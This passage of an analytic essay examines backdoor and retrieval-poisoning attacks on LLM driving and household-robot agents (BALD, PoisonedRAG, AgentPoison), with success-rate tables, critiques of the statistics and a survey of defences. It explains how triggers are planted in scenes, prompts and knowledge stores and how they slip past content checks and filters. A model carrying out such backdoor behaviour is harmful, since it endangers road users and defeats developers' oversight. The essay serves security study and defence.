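| Does the law apply? | Yes | No |
| Reasoning | Caution would be usual, but at this low speed the car should pass quickly and keep traffic moving | The car has to steer around the bin or stop |
| Decision | Accelerate | Decelerate |

The reasoning in the grey column sounds like ordinary driving advice. It describes the scene correctly, unlike the reasoning in the word-trigger example, which misreported which lane had the longer time to collision. But the conclusion doesn't follow, because a car can't get past a bin in its own lane by speeding up.

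The invented law helps the attacker in the same way as the false argument behind the word trigger, because the action is nearly settled once the model has written its ruling. The model still has to reach the right ruling, which is the harder step, but the format probably makes that easier too. A street description can include a dozen details about buildings, trees and road markings. The model restates the obstacle in its first sentence, which singles out the one detail that matters just before the model has to rule on it.

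### The kitchen

For the household robot, the trigger is any plan that involves the kitchen. In the published example, the robot's task is to put a dish in the sink. The model writes a normal program that walks to the kitchen, finds a plate and puts it in the sink. It then reviews the plan in a comment, writing that the plan went to the kitchen and that it must therefore follow an extra plan to fetch a knife and put it on the bed. Jiao and colleagues show the whole sequence in the VirtualHome simulator with a robot that was supposed to wash a dish.

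The model finds this trigger in the program it has just written, so the robot doesn't have to see a kitchen, and the trigger is a scene only in a loose sense. This makes it much easier to deliver than the bin, which a camera has to capture and a second model has to describe.

The prompt for this test also contains a worked example in which the robot puts a wine glass in a kitchen cabinet and the final review reports no cause for alarm. The backdoor usually overrides this example of a normal kitchen task. But the example also prompts the model to write a review, and the backdoor operates in that step. A developer who used a prompt format without a final review might weaken the attack by accident.

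### How often it works

The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | HighwayEnv | nuScenes | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 95.1 | 78 | 85 |
| LLaMA2 | 74.2 | 86 | – |
| PaLM2 | 100 | 36 | – |

The six driving results average 78.2%, while the word trigger scored 100% in all six cases. The abstract of the ICLR paper reports success rates "exceeding 65%" and reaching up to 90%, but PaLM2 scored only 36% on nuScenes, and two of the HighwayEnv results are above 90%. Chance doesn't explain PaLM2's low score, since 18 successes in 50 scenes give a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 50%, well below 65%. PaLM2 may have learned the trigger too narrowly, as its backdoor also fired on just 2% of the boundary scenarios in that test.

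I would give the nuScenes results more weight than the HighwayEnv results. Jiao and colleagues don't say which scene was the trigger on HighwayEnv. The backdoored GPT-3.5 also chose the wrong lane there in 22% of cases without any trigger, so some of the attacks counted as successful may be ordinary mistakes, as with BadChain.

On nuScenes, the model chooses from five actions and the attack needs a specific one, so it is less likely to succeed by chance. There is still no figure for how often a clean model accelerates in the same scenes. The overlap between test scenes and clean training scenes makes the accuracy results less reliable, but it matters less for measuring the attack. If anything, it makes the attack harder, because the model had probably learned a sensible decision for much of the same description. Adding one sentence about a bin was usually enough to change that decision.

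### Why a scene is harder to teach than a phrase

Jiao and colleagues attribute the lower success rates to the more abstract trigger. The phrase "In arcane parlance" is nearly the same string of characters every time and rarely appears in normal driving text. A bin in the road can be described as "a small gray trash bin directly ahead" or as an obstacle "positioned directly in the driving path". These words are also common in descriptions of harmless scenes, so the model has to react to a combination of them.

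A simple scoring rule shows what that requires. Let $g$, $b$ and $p$ be 1 when the object is grey, when it is a bin and when it is in the car's path, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the backdoor fires when

$$w_g\,g+w_b\,b+w_p\,p>\theta.$$

The backdoor fires only on a grey bin in the path if the three weights add up to more than the threshold $\theta$ and every pair of them adds up to less. For example, each weight could be 1 and the threshold 2.5. A rare phrase needs only one weight above the threshold. A neural network isn't a three-term sum, but the rule shows which training examples the attacker needs. Blue bins in the path keep $w_b+w_p$ below the threshold, grey mailboxes in the path keep $w_g+w_p$ below it, and grey bins outside the path keep $w_g+w_b$ below it.

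The BALD recipe's instructions for boundary scenes call for changing the colour or the object but don't mention position. Some of the clean street scenes may have a grey bin at the kerb, but the recipe doesn't ensure it. The model could therefore learn to accelerate whenever a grey bin is anywhere in view, which would be common on collection day.

The test can't rule this out, because its scenes don't consistently make the same distinction. To create the triggered test scenes, Jiao and colleagues gave a language model four sample sentences about a grey bin, one of which puts the bin on the right side of the road. Accelerating past a bin there may be good driving. Some of the recorded successes could therefore be harmless, and a model that had learned the "in front" part of the rule would score lower on such scenes.

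Abstraction may not be the only difficulty. Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison between triggers in the user's request and triggers in what the agent observes later, in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*. They trained LLaMA2 to shop on a simulated website. In the first attack, a request for sneakers made the agent search only for Adidas. In the second, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared in the results, it bought them without considering whether other products were better. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, each from 100 test requests.

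| Poisoned examples | Trigger in the request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37 | 17 |
| 10 | 51 | 48 |
| 20 | 73 | 49 |
| 30 | 83 | 50 |
| 40 | 100 | 78 |
| 50 | 100 | 78 |

Although the trigger in the search results is a brand name, which is about as concrete as a trigger can be, it worked less well than the trigger in the request at every dose. Yang and colleagues conclude that a model has more trouble noticing and acting on a trigger hidden in an observation than one in the request. The real gap may be slightly larger than the table shows, because a clean agent bought Adidas in 9% of the search-result tests but never met the criterion in the request tests.

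But the two attacks also demand different behaviour, which could account for part of the gap. An agent that searches only for Adidas has little else to choose from, whereas the other agent must pick Adidas from a list of competing products that may suit the user better. BALD on nuScenes doesn't have this problem because both triggers are meant to cause acceleration, although the amount and form of the poisoned training data differ.

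### From a bin on the road to a sentence in a prompt

The appeal of BALD-scene is that a physical object sets it off, but in the nuScenes test the object appeared only in text. The researchers took GPT-4's descriptions of real street scenes and had a language model insert a sentence about a grey bin. The 78%, 86% and 36% success rates therefore measure how often the attack works when the text already mentions the bin.

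The training scenes came from images of a simulated bin, but they don't show that a captioning model would report the bin. The instructions to GPT-4 stated that a grey bin was always in the road ahead and that GPT-4 should make one up if it couldn't see it. This is a reasonable way to produce clean training data, but it leaves no evidence of how often GPT-4 would have noticed the bin without help.

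For a real car, the chance that a single decision goes wrong is roughly

$$P(\text{accelerate})\approx P(\text{text reports a grey bin ahead})\times P(\text{accelerate}\mid\text{report}),$$

and the study measures only the second factor. If the captioning model reported the bin correctly half the time, the 78% for GPT-3.5 would fall to 39%. A car makes many decisions as it approaches an obstacle, so one missed report wouldn't necessarily save it, but errors from one moment to the next may well have the same cause. A bin that looks black at dusk will probably look black in the next frame too.

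The first factor also depends on choices the developer makes after downloading the model. One captioning model may output "grey trash bin" where another outputs "container" or "debris". A template that lists only the lanes and the times to collision, like the one in the BALD highway example, would leave out the bin. The attacker can respond by training on more varied descriptions, or by picking a scene that any description would have to include, such as a pedestrian ahead. The second option makes the trigger easier to deliver and makes it occur much more often.

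Models that work directly from images don't need the text description, but they still have the perception problem. In *BEAT*, Zhan, Ha and colleagues (2025) planted object triggers in household agents of this kind and traced many failed attacks to objects that were small or partly hidden.

### Other triggers in the surroundings

Software agents have the same weakness, and they can read a trigger more reliably because their surroundings are already digital. *BadAgent* (2024) distinguishes an active attack, in which the attacker types the trigger into the agent's input, from a passive one, in which the attacker leaves it somewhere the agent will look. For example, *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) describes a backdoor that fires when a directory contains a particular file. An agent that lists the directory reads the file name exactly as the attacker wrote it.

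The attacker can also be passive during training. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) covers attacks in which the attacker only plants triggers in the environment, and the developer then collects the poisoned behaviour while recording an agent's runs as training data. This would be hard to do with a trash bin, because a normal driver slows down for a bin on a real road and the recordings would teach the right response.

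A trigger can also be the way other vehicles move over time. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks Against Offline RL Agents* uses the paths of one or more other vehicles as the trigger and specifies their movements with formal rules. The attack targets driving agents trained by reinforcement learning, which involves no text description. An attacker could produce this trigger by driving nearby in the right pattern, without leaving an object behind.

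An attacker can also require words and a scene together. Huang and colleagues describe an attack on code that an LLM writes for a vehicle. The harmless instruction "stop in front of the bus" makes the vehicle accelerate if a dog is also in the camera's view. The instruction contains no odd phrase, but the attacker needs the instruction and the dog to occur together.

*Silent Sabotage* (Obidov, Akki and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot's own recent movements as the trigger. It classes the BALD triggers as external and presents its own as the first internal trigger for robots. The label "external" is accurate for the bin trigger, but the kitchen trigger is close to internal, since the model detects it from actions it has planned itself.

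Obidov and colleagues' method needs no fine-tuning. The attacker sells access to a robot controller and hides a rule in its system prompt, which the customer can't see. Under this rule, the robot must stop if it has just turned clockwise, stepped right and stepped left. The researchers tested the attack in a simulator with three models of four-legged robot and three open LLMs with 27 to 72 billion parameters. The robot had four minutes to find its way out of a room, and the attack counted as successful if the robot didn't get out. It succeeded in all ten trials of every combination but one, where a robot that started close to the door escaped before the researchers introduced the trigger.

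They introduced the trigger by writing the three movements into the robot's action history after its first twenty steps. The near-perfect score therefore has the same limit as the BALD result on nuScenes. The score shows that the model follows the rule once the trigger is in its input, but not how often a robot would make those three movements in that order by itself.

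## How can correct stored knowledge carry a trigger?

The knowledge trigger (BALD-RAG) is meant to combine the reliability of the word trigger with the easier delivery of the scenario trigger. A distinctive scene makes the system retrieve a particular stored entry, and a rare phrase in that entry activates the backdoor. The attacker never edits the prompt, because the retriever inserts the phrase.

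### Finding the closest entry

The retriever compares the current scene with each stored entry by the direction of their vectors, which is similar for texts with similar meanings. For a scene with vector $u$ and a stored entry with vector $v$, the similarity is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Jiao and colleagues calculate it with Sentence-BERT, a language model made for comparing sentences.

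The system retrieves the entry with the highest score, even if that score is low. A poisoned entry therefore doesn't have to resemble the current scene closely, as long as every other entry resembles it less. The size and contents of the store matter for this reason, as the street-scene results show.

### Good advice with a phrase inside

The published highway entry describes a red Mazda CX-5 with its hazard lights on, stopped or slow in the car's lane. The time to collision is 4.8 seconds in the left lane and 7.7 seconds in the right, and the entry correctly recommends the right lane. One step misstates which lane the car starts in, but the advice doesn't depend on it. The only sign of an attack is the phrase "in Arcane parlance" in the middle of the description. An engineer searching the store for dangerous advice would have no reason to remove this entry.

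The backdoored model then gets the scene from the word-trigger example, this time without the trigger phrase. It again cites the "Arcane parlance rule" and stays in the dangerous left lane, the opposite of the entry's advice. Unlike in BadChain, the false reasoning comes from the model's weights, and the entry supplies only the phrase.

The attack therefore needs both a backdoored model and a planted entry. The entry's advice is correct, so it doesn't harm a clean model, and the backdoor stays inactive unless the entry puts the trigger phrase in the model's input. A developer could test the model on ordinary scenes and review the store line by line without finding anything wrong.

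Splitting the trigger also lets the attacker change the target scene after training. In the published highway training example, the stored entry mentions the Mazda but the current scene does not. Throughout the training data, a wrong decision follows whenever the retrieved entry contains the phrase, so the model does not need to learn anything about Mazdas. To target a school bus instead, the attacker would write a new entry. With a scenario trigger, the attacker would have to retrain the model and get the developer to install the new version.

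The nuScenes test gives some support for this. Its published training entry describes a street at night with a car ahead and no trash bin, whereas the poisoned entries in the test described grey bins. The backdoor still fired whenever the system retrieved a poisoned entry. The phrase is much harder to change than the scene because it is fixed in the weights once the model is released.

### Retrieval times activation

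The attack can fail in two places, so its overall success rate is a product:

$$P(\text{attack succeeds})=P(\text{entry retrieved})\times P(\text{backdoor fires}\mid\text{entry retrieved}).$$

On nuScenes, Jiao and colleagues report 35.5% overall and 100% once the entry has been retrieved. With 31 test scenes, that is

$$\frac{11}{31}\times\frac{11}{11}=35.5\%.$$

GPT-3.5, LLaMA2 and PaLM2 all have this score because they used the same retriever, and the decision module plays no part in retrieval. The retriever found a poisoned entry in the same 11 scenes each time, so the three scores are one measurement of retrieval, with a 95% confidence interval from about 21% to 53%. The 100% is also uncertain, because 11 successes out of 11 are compatible with a true rate as low as 72%.

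The retriever found a poisoned entry in only 11 of the 31 scenes, which is low for such an easy test. The store held 28 entries, three of them poisoned, so picking at random would have found a poisoned one 10.7% of the time, or in about three scenes. The poisoned entries and the test scenes also came from the same simulated situation, a grey bin in front of the car, while the 25 clean entries described real streets. A store in real use could hold thousands of entries, many of them closer to the current scene than the attacker's.

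On HighwayEnv, where the target was the red Mazda, the overall success rates were far higher, at 100% for GPT-3.5, 96.8% for LLaMA2 and 95.2% for PaLM2. The GPT-3.5 score implies that the retriever found the poisoned entry every time, because GPT-3.5 made no mistakes without the trigger. If the other two models faced the same scenes, their failures (about four of 124 cases for LLaMA2 and six for PaLM2) must have occurred because the backdoor did not fire even though the phrase was in the prompt.

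Jiao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two tests to how specific the scene is. A red Mazda CX-5 with hazard lights is rarer and more detailed than a grey trash bin, so its description stands out more. This is plausible, but the highway text is also only a few sentences long, while the street descriptions are much longer. If a text's vector were the average of its sentences' vectors, a sentence about the Mazda would contribute about a third of the vector for a three-sentence description, and a sentence about the bin only a tenth of the vector for a ten-sentence one. Jiao and colleagues didn't test a specific scene in a long description or a general one in a short description, so their results can't separate the effects of specificity and length.

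A very specific scene also has a drawback for the attacker, because it rarely occurs by chance. Somebody would have to park the right car in the right lane, and the scenario descriptor would have to report its make. Cars in HighwayEnv have no make, so the researchers must have written the Mazda into the text, much as they wrote the bin into the street scenes.

In the household test, the knife ended up on the bed in every triggered run, while success on normal tasks stayed at 40%, the same as for the clean model. Ordinary driving accuracy also mostly held up. The exception was PaLM2 on nuScenes, which scored 72% with the backdoor and 84% without it, but that difference is only six scenes out of 50 and could be due to chance.

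### Outvoting the poisoned entry

Jiao and colleagues tested whether clean examples could counteract a bad entry by keeping one entry with the trigger phrase in the prompt and adding clean ones. With two more clean examples, PaLM2 mostly went back to correct decisions, but GPT-3.5 kept giving the attacker's decision nearly every time. They write that GPT-3.5 still did this with ten clean examples, but their published plot stops at four, so that sentence is the only evidence for the result at ten.

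The test covers only the second factor in the product, since the poisoned entry is always present. In practice, the obvious way to get more examples is to retrieve the top three or five entries instead of the top one, which can only raise the first factor. A poisoned entry that ranked second on nuScenes would have had no effect in the original test, but it would enter the prompt if the system retrieved three. Retrieving more entries would therefore make the attack more likely to succeed against a model like the backdoored GPT-3.5, which reacts to the phrase whatever surrounds it. A fixed set of clean examples chosen by the developer would avoid this problem but still leave GPT-3.5 exposed.

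### Poisoned stores without a poisoned model

Earlier attacks on knowledge stores put the harmful content in the stored entry and did not change the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false answers to chosen questions, such as "Tim Cook" as the answer to who runs OpenAI. They identified two conditions that every planted text must meet. The system must retrieve the text for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the text must lead the model to the false answer (the generation condition). These conditions correspond to the two factors in the BALD-RAG product.

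The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question is easy to retrieve but contains no answer. Zou and colleagues therefore built each text from two parts. In the version for an attacker who can't inspect the retriever, the first part is the target question and the second is a passage that supports the false answer. Adding five such texts per question to a store of 2.7 million clean ones produced the false answer 97% of the time on a set of common search questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a 2025 follow-up, reduced the number to one.

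PoisonedRAG had already resolved much of this conflict by splitting the text, although Jiao and colleagues present their own split between scene and phrase as the solution. BALD-RAG's advance is that the second part no longer has to contain anything false. PoisonedRAG's high retrieval rate also depends on knowing the question in advance. When Zou and colleagues reworded the questions, success on the same set fell from 97% to 87%. A street scene never repeats word for word, which may be another reason the bin entries did so much worse.

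Clean texts weaken PoisonedRAG. By default, the system retrieved five texts, nearly all of them poisoned. When it retrieved more, the additional texts were clean and the attack's success rate fell. An unmodified model treats the retrieved texts as evidence, so correct texts can outweigh false ones. Correct texts don't counter the backdoor in GPT-3.5 this way, because the entry carrying the trigger is also correct and they don't contradict it.

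*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked a driving agent more directly. The paper describes a search for a short string of tokens that moves any query containing it into an otherwise empty region of the vector space. The planted entries contain the same string, so they are the closest matches to such a query. Each entry shows a harmful action, such as a sudden stop, for the model to copy. The attack needs no fine-tuning, but, as with the word trigger, the attacker has to get the string into the agent's query.

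| Attack | Is the model altered? | What the planted entry contains | What has to be in the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALD-RAG | Yes | Correct advice and a rare phrase | A matching scene |
| PoisonedRAG | No | A false answer | The chosen question |
| AgentPoison | No | A harmful example and an optimised string | The same string |

In *AgentPoison*, Chen and colleagues added 20 poisoned experiences to a driving agent's store of 23,000. With GPT-3.5 and one of the two types of retriever, the agent retrieved only poisoned entries in 80.0% of tests. It then chose the attacker's action in 68.5% of those cases, so both steps succeeded in 54.8% of tests. The optimised string retrieved the attacker's entries far more reliably than the grey bin did, from a store about 800 times as large, but the unmodified model then chose the attacker's action less often than a backdoored one.

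Chen and colleagues also found that 56.8% of runs ended in the intended harm, such as a collision. They don't report how often this happens without an attack, so it is unclear how much of the harm the attack caused. With a rival method for choosing the string, all the retrieved entries were poisoned in only 18.5% of tests, yet 37.8% of runs ended in harm. Some of those cases may be due to partly poisoned retrievals and others to ordinary bad driving.

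### Newer models

The attacks that need no backdoored model still work on much newer systems. *BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran seven attacks on four kinds of agent, including a driving agent, where the attacker's goal is unsafe control such as a sudden stop. The figures below are percentages for the driving task.

| Model | Task success without attack | PoisonedRAG: attack success | AgentPoison: attack success |
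|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5 | 37.8 | 39.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 80.0 | 48.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.5 | 77.2 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 57.5 | 75.6 | 95.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 44.5 | 72.4 | 82.9 |

GPT-5-mini drove much better than GPT-4o-mini but was about as easy to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most resistant of the five models, but more than a third of the attacks on it still succeeded. Among five open models, resistance to one attack was a poor predictor of resistance to the other. PoisonedRAG succeeded 77.5% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 14.9% on Qwen2.5-72B, whereas AgentPoison succeeded 39.5% of the time on DeepSeek-R1 and 80.5% on Qwen2.5-72B.

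These agents drove poorly even without an attack, and Feng and colleagues don't report how often the agents stopped suddenly when they weren't attacked. The rates therefore probably overstate the effect of the planted entries. Their broader claim, that memory is the weakest part of an agent, also depends on the task. For OpenAI's models, attacks through memory succeeded 78% of the time on average, compared with 44% for attacks on planning and 60% for attacks through tools. The memory average excludes a web-browsing task in which memory attacks never succeeded against Claude and succeeded less than 9% of the time against GPT-4o-mini.

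BALD-RAG is not among the seven attacks, so there is no comparable result for it on these models. But the table weakens the case for using it, because an attacker who can write to a knowledge store may get a dangerous decision from an unmodified model, without publishing a backdoored one and waiting for somebody to install it. The backdoor is useful mainly when somebody checks the entries for bad advice, or when the unmodified model is good at ignoring such advice.

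### Guarding the store

An attacker doesn't always need permission to edit the store. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that save their own memories, the attacker only changes the result of a tool that the agent uses. The agent writes the poisoned result into its memory when the session ends and can retrieve it in later sessions. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), the attacker supplies a backdoored retriever that keeps fetching a document already in the store, so no text has to be planted.

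Checking the content of stored entries is a poor defence against BALD-RAG. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) shows what such checks can miss even without a backdoor. One memory entry told a vehicle's assistant not to exceed about 45 km/h because of "minor internal issues", and in one scenario the target speed dropped from 80 to 40 km/h. The safety check approved the change because it tested only physical limits. Comparing the entry with the vehicle's real condition could have exposed it as false, but a check of that kind would not catch the Mazda entry, which is correct.

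Several recent defences compare the retrieved texts with each other. *RAGSentinel* (2026) looks for a consensus among their vectors and argues that checking surface text alone is inadequate because the attacker controls that text. Looking for a consensus is a reasonable defence against false entries, since clean texts should disagree with them. But the BALD-RAG entry gives the same advice as the clean ones, so comparing their advice would not expose it, although the trigger phrase might still shift its vector enough to notice.

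Replacing the retriever may not help either. *RAGuard* (2026) found that its poisoned texts had almost no effect on BM25, a search method that matches keywords instead of comparing vectors. But BM25 gives extra weight to rare words that the query and the entry share, such as "Mazda" and "CX-5", so it would probably retrieve the BALD-RAG entry at least as reliably as vector search does.

Defences that rewrite the entry look more promising. In *Cordon-MAS* (2026), the component that writes the final answer never sees the retrieved text, only claims extracted from it. "In Arcane parlance" contains no claim, so it would probably disappear during extraction. Agents that summarise memories before saving them, a design discussed in *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), might remove the phrase by accident. A model other than the backdoored one would have to do the rewriting, and the additional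 model calls would slow down a car's decisions. *Cordon-MAS* and *RAGuard* were built for answering questions, and neither has results for driving.

Defenders can also search the store for unusual entries. *MEMSAD* (2026) treats this as a game in which the defender chooses a detector first and the attacker then adapts to it. For BALD-RAG the order is partly reversed, because the attacker can rewrite the scene at any time but has to keep using the phrase that the released model learned. A defender who finds that phrase in one entry can search the store for it and delete every match.

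The simplest defence is to do without the store, which may do little harm to highway driving performance. Jia and Li (2026), in *When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?*, gave GPT-4o-mini ten different sets of past experiences for a merging task in HighwayEnv. Retrieval by cosine similarity led to fewer collisions than no memory with only one of the ten sets. On average, it lowered the share of collision-free runs by about 20 percentage points. Their model was not fine-tuned, but in the BALD results for clean fine-tuned models, retrieval did not improve any of the three models on HighwayEnv. On nuScenes, only PaLM2 improved by more than two scenes out of 50.

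## Which trigger is hardest to notice?

Which trigger is hardest to notice depends on where a developer looks. The scenario trigger is the hardest to find in the model's input, because a grey bin looks like an ordinary part of the street. But it lowers ordinary driving accuracy the most, and it can appear in the model's reasoning even in scenes where the backdoor stays off. The word and knowledge triggers add an odd phrase to the text but barely change ordinary performance. The table ranks the three triggers on four tests, with 1 for the hardest to notice.

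| Test | Word | Scenario | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the input look odd? | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Does a clean model react to the trigger? | 2 (tie) | 1 | 2 (tie) |
| Does the backdoored model do worse on ordinary tasks? | 1 (tie) | 3 | 1 (tie) |
| Does its reasoning reveal the backdoor? | 1 (tie) | 3 | 1 (tie) |

A backdoor can also come to light because it fires by accident, or because somebody recovers the trigger from the model's weights.

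### What a reader of the prompt would see

The word trigger produces a sentence that begins "If choosing the left lane in Arcane parlance", and anyone who read it would probably notice the odd wording. He, Jiang and colleagues argue in *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (2025) that people and filters can easily pick out unusual trigger words, so their attack uses an ordinary request about the form of the answer, such as asking for a brief reply. It succeeded 94.3% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo.

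A trigger phrase may go unnoticed if nobody reads the prompt. The car's software generates a new prompt for every decision, and the phrase appears only during the attack. An attacker with enough access to insert the phrase might also be able to delete it from the logs.

With the knowledge trigger, the query about the current scene looks normal and the phrase is in a retrieved example. In the published street entry, it is a three-word sentence at the end of a description of a road at night, which makes it less prominent than a phrase in the middle of the question. But it stays in the store as long as the entry does, so an auditor has plenty of time to find it. The knowledge trigger's second place in the table therefore depends on nobody auditing the store for odd wording as well as for bad advice.

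The scenario trigger adds no odd words. A passenger or another driver could see the bin, which is unusual in the middle of a lane, but they would have no reason to connect it with the car's software. The household version doesn't need a misplaced object, because a robot goes to the kitchen every day.

### Whether a clean model reacts

Jiao and colleagues concede that users might notice an uncommon phrase. As evidence that the phrase is still stealthy, they report the benign distinguishability rate, which is the change in a clean model's accuracy when the phrase is added. The figures below give this rate in percentage points, for general models and for models after benign fine-tuning.

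| Clean model | HighwayEnv, general | HighwayEnv, fine-tuned | nuScenes, general | nuScenes, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −4.8 | −1.6 | +10.0 | −2.0 |
| LLaMA2 | −2.4 | 0.0 | −2.0 | +4.0 |
| PaLM2 | −2.4 | −0.8 | +6.0 | −8.0 |
| GPT-3.5 with RAG | −3.2 | 0.0 | −6.0 | −4.0 |
| LLaMA2 with RAG | −1.2 | −1.7 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| PaLM2 with RAG | −3.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The definition leaves unclear whether a negative rate means the score rose or fell. The fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 100% on HighwayEnv without the phrase, so its −1.6 can only be a loss. Jiao and colleagues also write that a lower rate means better stealth, which can't be right for negative values, because a fall of eight points is a stronger reaction than no change. Stealth should therefore be judged by the size of the change.

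The twelve changes on HighwayEnv are small, but none is positive. The average loss is 1.8 points, or about two cases in 124. The phrase probably confuses clean models slightly, perhaps because it interrupts the sentence that contains the numbers. A developer would hardly notice an effect of that size.

The nuScenes values vary much more, from −8 to +10, but these extremes represent only four scenes lost and five gained. If the phrase had no systematic effect, any decision it changed would be as likely to become right as wrong. Even if exactly five decisions changed and all five improved, five changes would all be in the same direction about 6% of the time by chance alone. One or two such results among twelve values would not be surprising.

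A rate near zero isn't reassuring either, because gains and losses cancel. If the phrase turned five right decisions into wrong ones and five wrong ones into right ones, the rate would be zero. A change from one wrong action to another would not count at all. The general LLaMA2 with RAG has a rate of 0.0 on nuScenes, but it got only 2% of the scenes right to begin with, so very few decisions could change from right to wrong. The share of scenes in which the decision changes at all would be a better measure, but Jiao and colleagues don't report it.

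More scenes would make the rate more precise, but it would still measure whether a model's decisions change, not whether a person would notice the wording. A rare phrase with no connection to the subject is easy for a model to ignore and, for the same reason, easy for a reader to spot. The results support the claim that clean models mostly ignore "In arcane parlance", but Jiao and colleagues didn't ask anyone to look for it, so they don't show that an engineer would overlook it.

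The scenario trigger has no such rate. A clean model slows down for a bin in the road, and nobody would find that suspicious.

### What the backdoor costs in ordinary driving

The triggers rank in the opposite order here. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each backdoored model's clean accuracy and that of the same model after benign fine-tuning. For the knowledge trigger, the comparison is with a fine-tuned model that also uses retrieval.

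| Test and model | Word | Scenario | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighwayEnv, GPT-3.5 | −0.8 | −22.0 | 0.0 |
| HighwayEnv, LLaMA2 | 0.0 | −6.5 | +1.6 |
| HighwayEnv, PaLM2 | −2.4 | −18.6 | −0.8 |
| nuScenes, GPT-3.5 | +2.0 | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| nuScenes, LLaMA2 | +4.0 | −4.0 | +6.0 |
| nuScenes, PaLM2 | −2.0 | −4.0 | −12.0 |

The average change is close to zero for the word trigger, about −1 point for the knowledge trigger and −10.5 points for the scenario trigger. On HighwayEnv, training with the scenario trigger lowered GPT-3.5's score from 100% to 78% and PaLM2's from 99.2% to 80.6%.

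Jiao and colleagues conclude that their backdoored models perform comparably to benign fine-tuned ones. That is fair for the word trigger and mostly fair for the knowledge trigger, but wrong for the scenario trigger on HighwayEnv. The task there is to compare two numbers and pick the lane with the larger one, and the backdoored model fails more than one time in five while the benign model never fails. The backdoored model also falls short of their own threat model, which requires the attacker's model to roughly match a clean fine-tuned one.

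On nuScenes, the three scenario models' scores fell by two to four scenes out of 50. Each drop could be chance, though all three scores fell. The extra training steps that keep the backdoor from firing by accident don't seem to be responsible, since GPT-3.5 scored 66% on nuScenes without them and 64% with all of them.

In the same discussion, Jiao and colleagues also make the weaker claim that the scenario models still significantly outperform general ones. On HighwayEnv, this clearly holds for LLaMA2 (41.9% to 93.5%) and PaLM2 (61.3% to 80.6%). GPT-3.5 rose only from 68.8% to 78%, and PaLM2 gained only two scenes on nuScenes.

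Whether a developer would notice depends on what they compare the model's score with. They would see an improvement in every case if they knew only the general model's score, but would choose a second fine-tuned model if they had one. On the highway task they don't need a second model, because the right answer follows from the prompt and a score well below 100% should raise questions.

The household test doesn't show how much the kitchen backdoor harms performance on ordinary tasks. The scenario-trigger model finished 67% of its ordinary tasks and the clean fine-tuned model finished 40%, but these figures aren't comparable because the 67% comes from a separate set of 19 tasks outside the kitchen, for which GPT-4's own programs defined success.

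### Deleting the words that don't fit

A filter may catch an odd phrase that no person reads. Jiao and colleagues tested ONION, which Qi and colleagues proposed in 2021. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $n$ words,

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log P(w_j\mid w_1,\dots,w_{j-1})\Big),$$

so fluent text has a low perplexity and text with out-of-place words has a high one. As *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) sets out the procedure, ONION first calculates the perplexity $p_0$ of the whole input. It then removes the first word, calculates the perplexity again, puts the word back and does the same for every other word. Each word gets a suspicion score

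$$f_i=p_0-p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the perplexity without word $i$. A high score means that the text reads more smoothly without that word. In the original rule, which *Backdoor Learning on Sequence to Sequence Models* (2023) describes, ONION deletes every word whose score exceeds a threshold. Jiao and colleagues instead deleted a fixed number of the highest-scoring words. Apart from the running time, the figures are percentages, and the baselines match those for GPT-3.5 on nuScenes.

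| Words deleted | Word trigger: clean accuracy | Word trigger: attack success | Scenario trigger: clean accuracy | Scenario trigger: attack success | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 100 | 64 | 78 | 1× |
| 1 | 74 | 100 | 64 | 78 | 7.94× |
| 5 | 74 | 80 | 64 | 80 | 8.03× |
| 10 | 64 | 24 | 60 | 76 | 7.73× |

Deleting ten words stopped most of the word-trigger attacks, but accuracy fell by ten points, or five scenes. Five deletions weren't enough, which is surprising because the trigger has only three words. One likely reason is that ONION tests words one at a time. Removing only "arcane" leaves "in parlance", which reads no better, so the three words may not get high scores. Street descriptions also contain other unusual words that can score higher than the trigger words.

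ONION here deletes ten words from every description, even those that contain nothing suspicious, which may explain part of the accuracy loss. A threshold would leave most clean text alone, but it might also miss more triggers.

The running time barely depends on how many words ONION deletes, because scoring takes nearly all the time. A description of 100 words needs 101 perplexity calculations. These are independent, so better hardware could run them in parallel, but an eightfold delay would be hard to accept in a car. The filter's position also matters, because the word trigger requires an attacker inside the system, who might be able to insert the phrase after the filter has run.

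Deletion did almost nothing against the scenario trigger. The words "grey", "trash" and "bin" fit a street description, so ONION is no more likely to delete them than other words. Deleting them would also hide a real obstacle from the car.

Jiao and colleagues didn't test ONION against the knowledge trigger. A filter that checks only the current query would miss the phrase, because it is in the retrieved entry. But a developer could filter each entry once, when it enters the store, so the delay would hardly matter. This may be the best use for ONION among the three attacks, although here too it would have to handle a three-word phrase.

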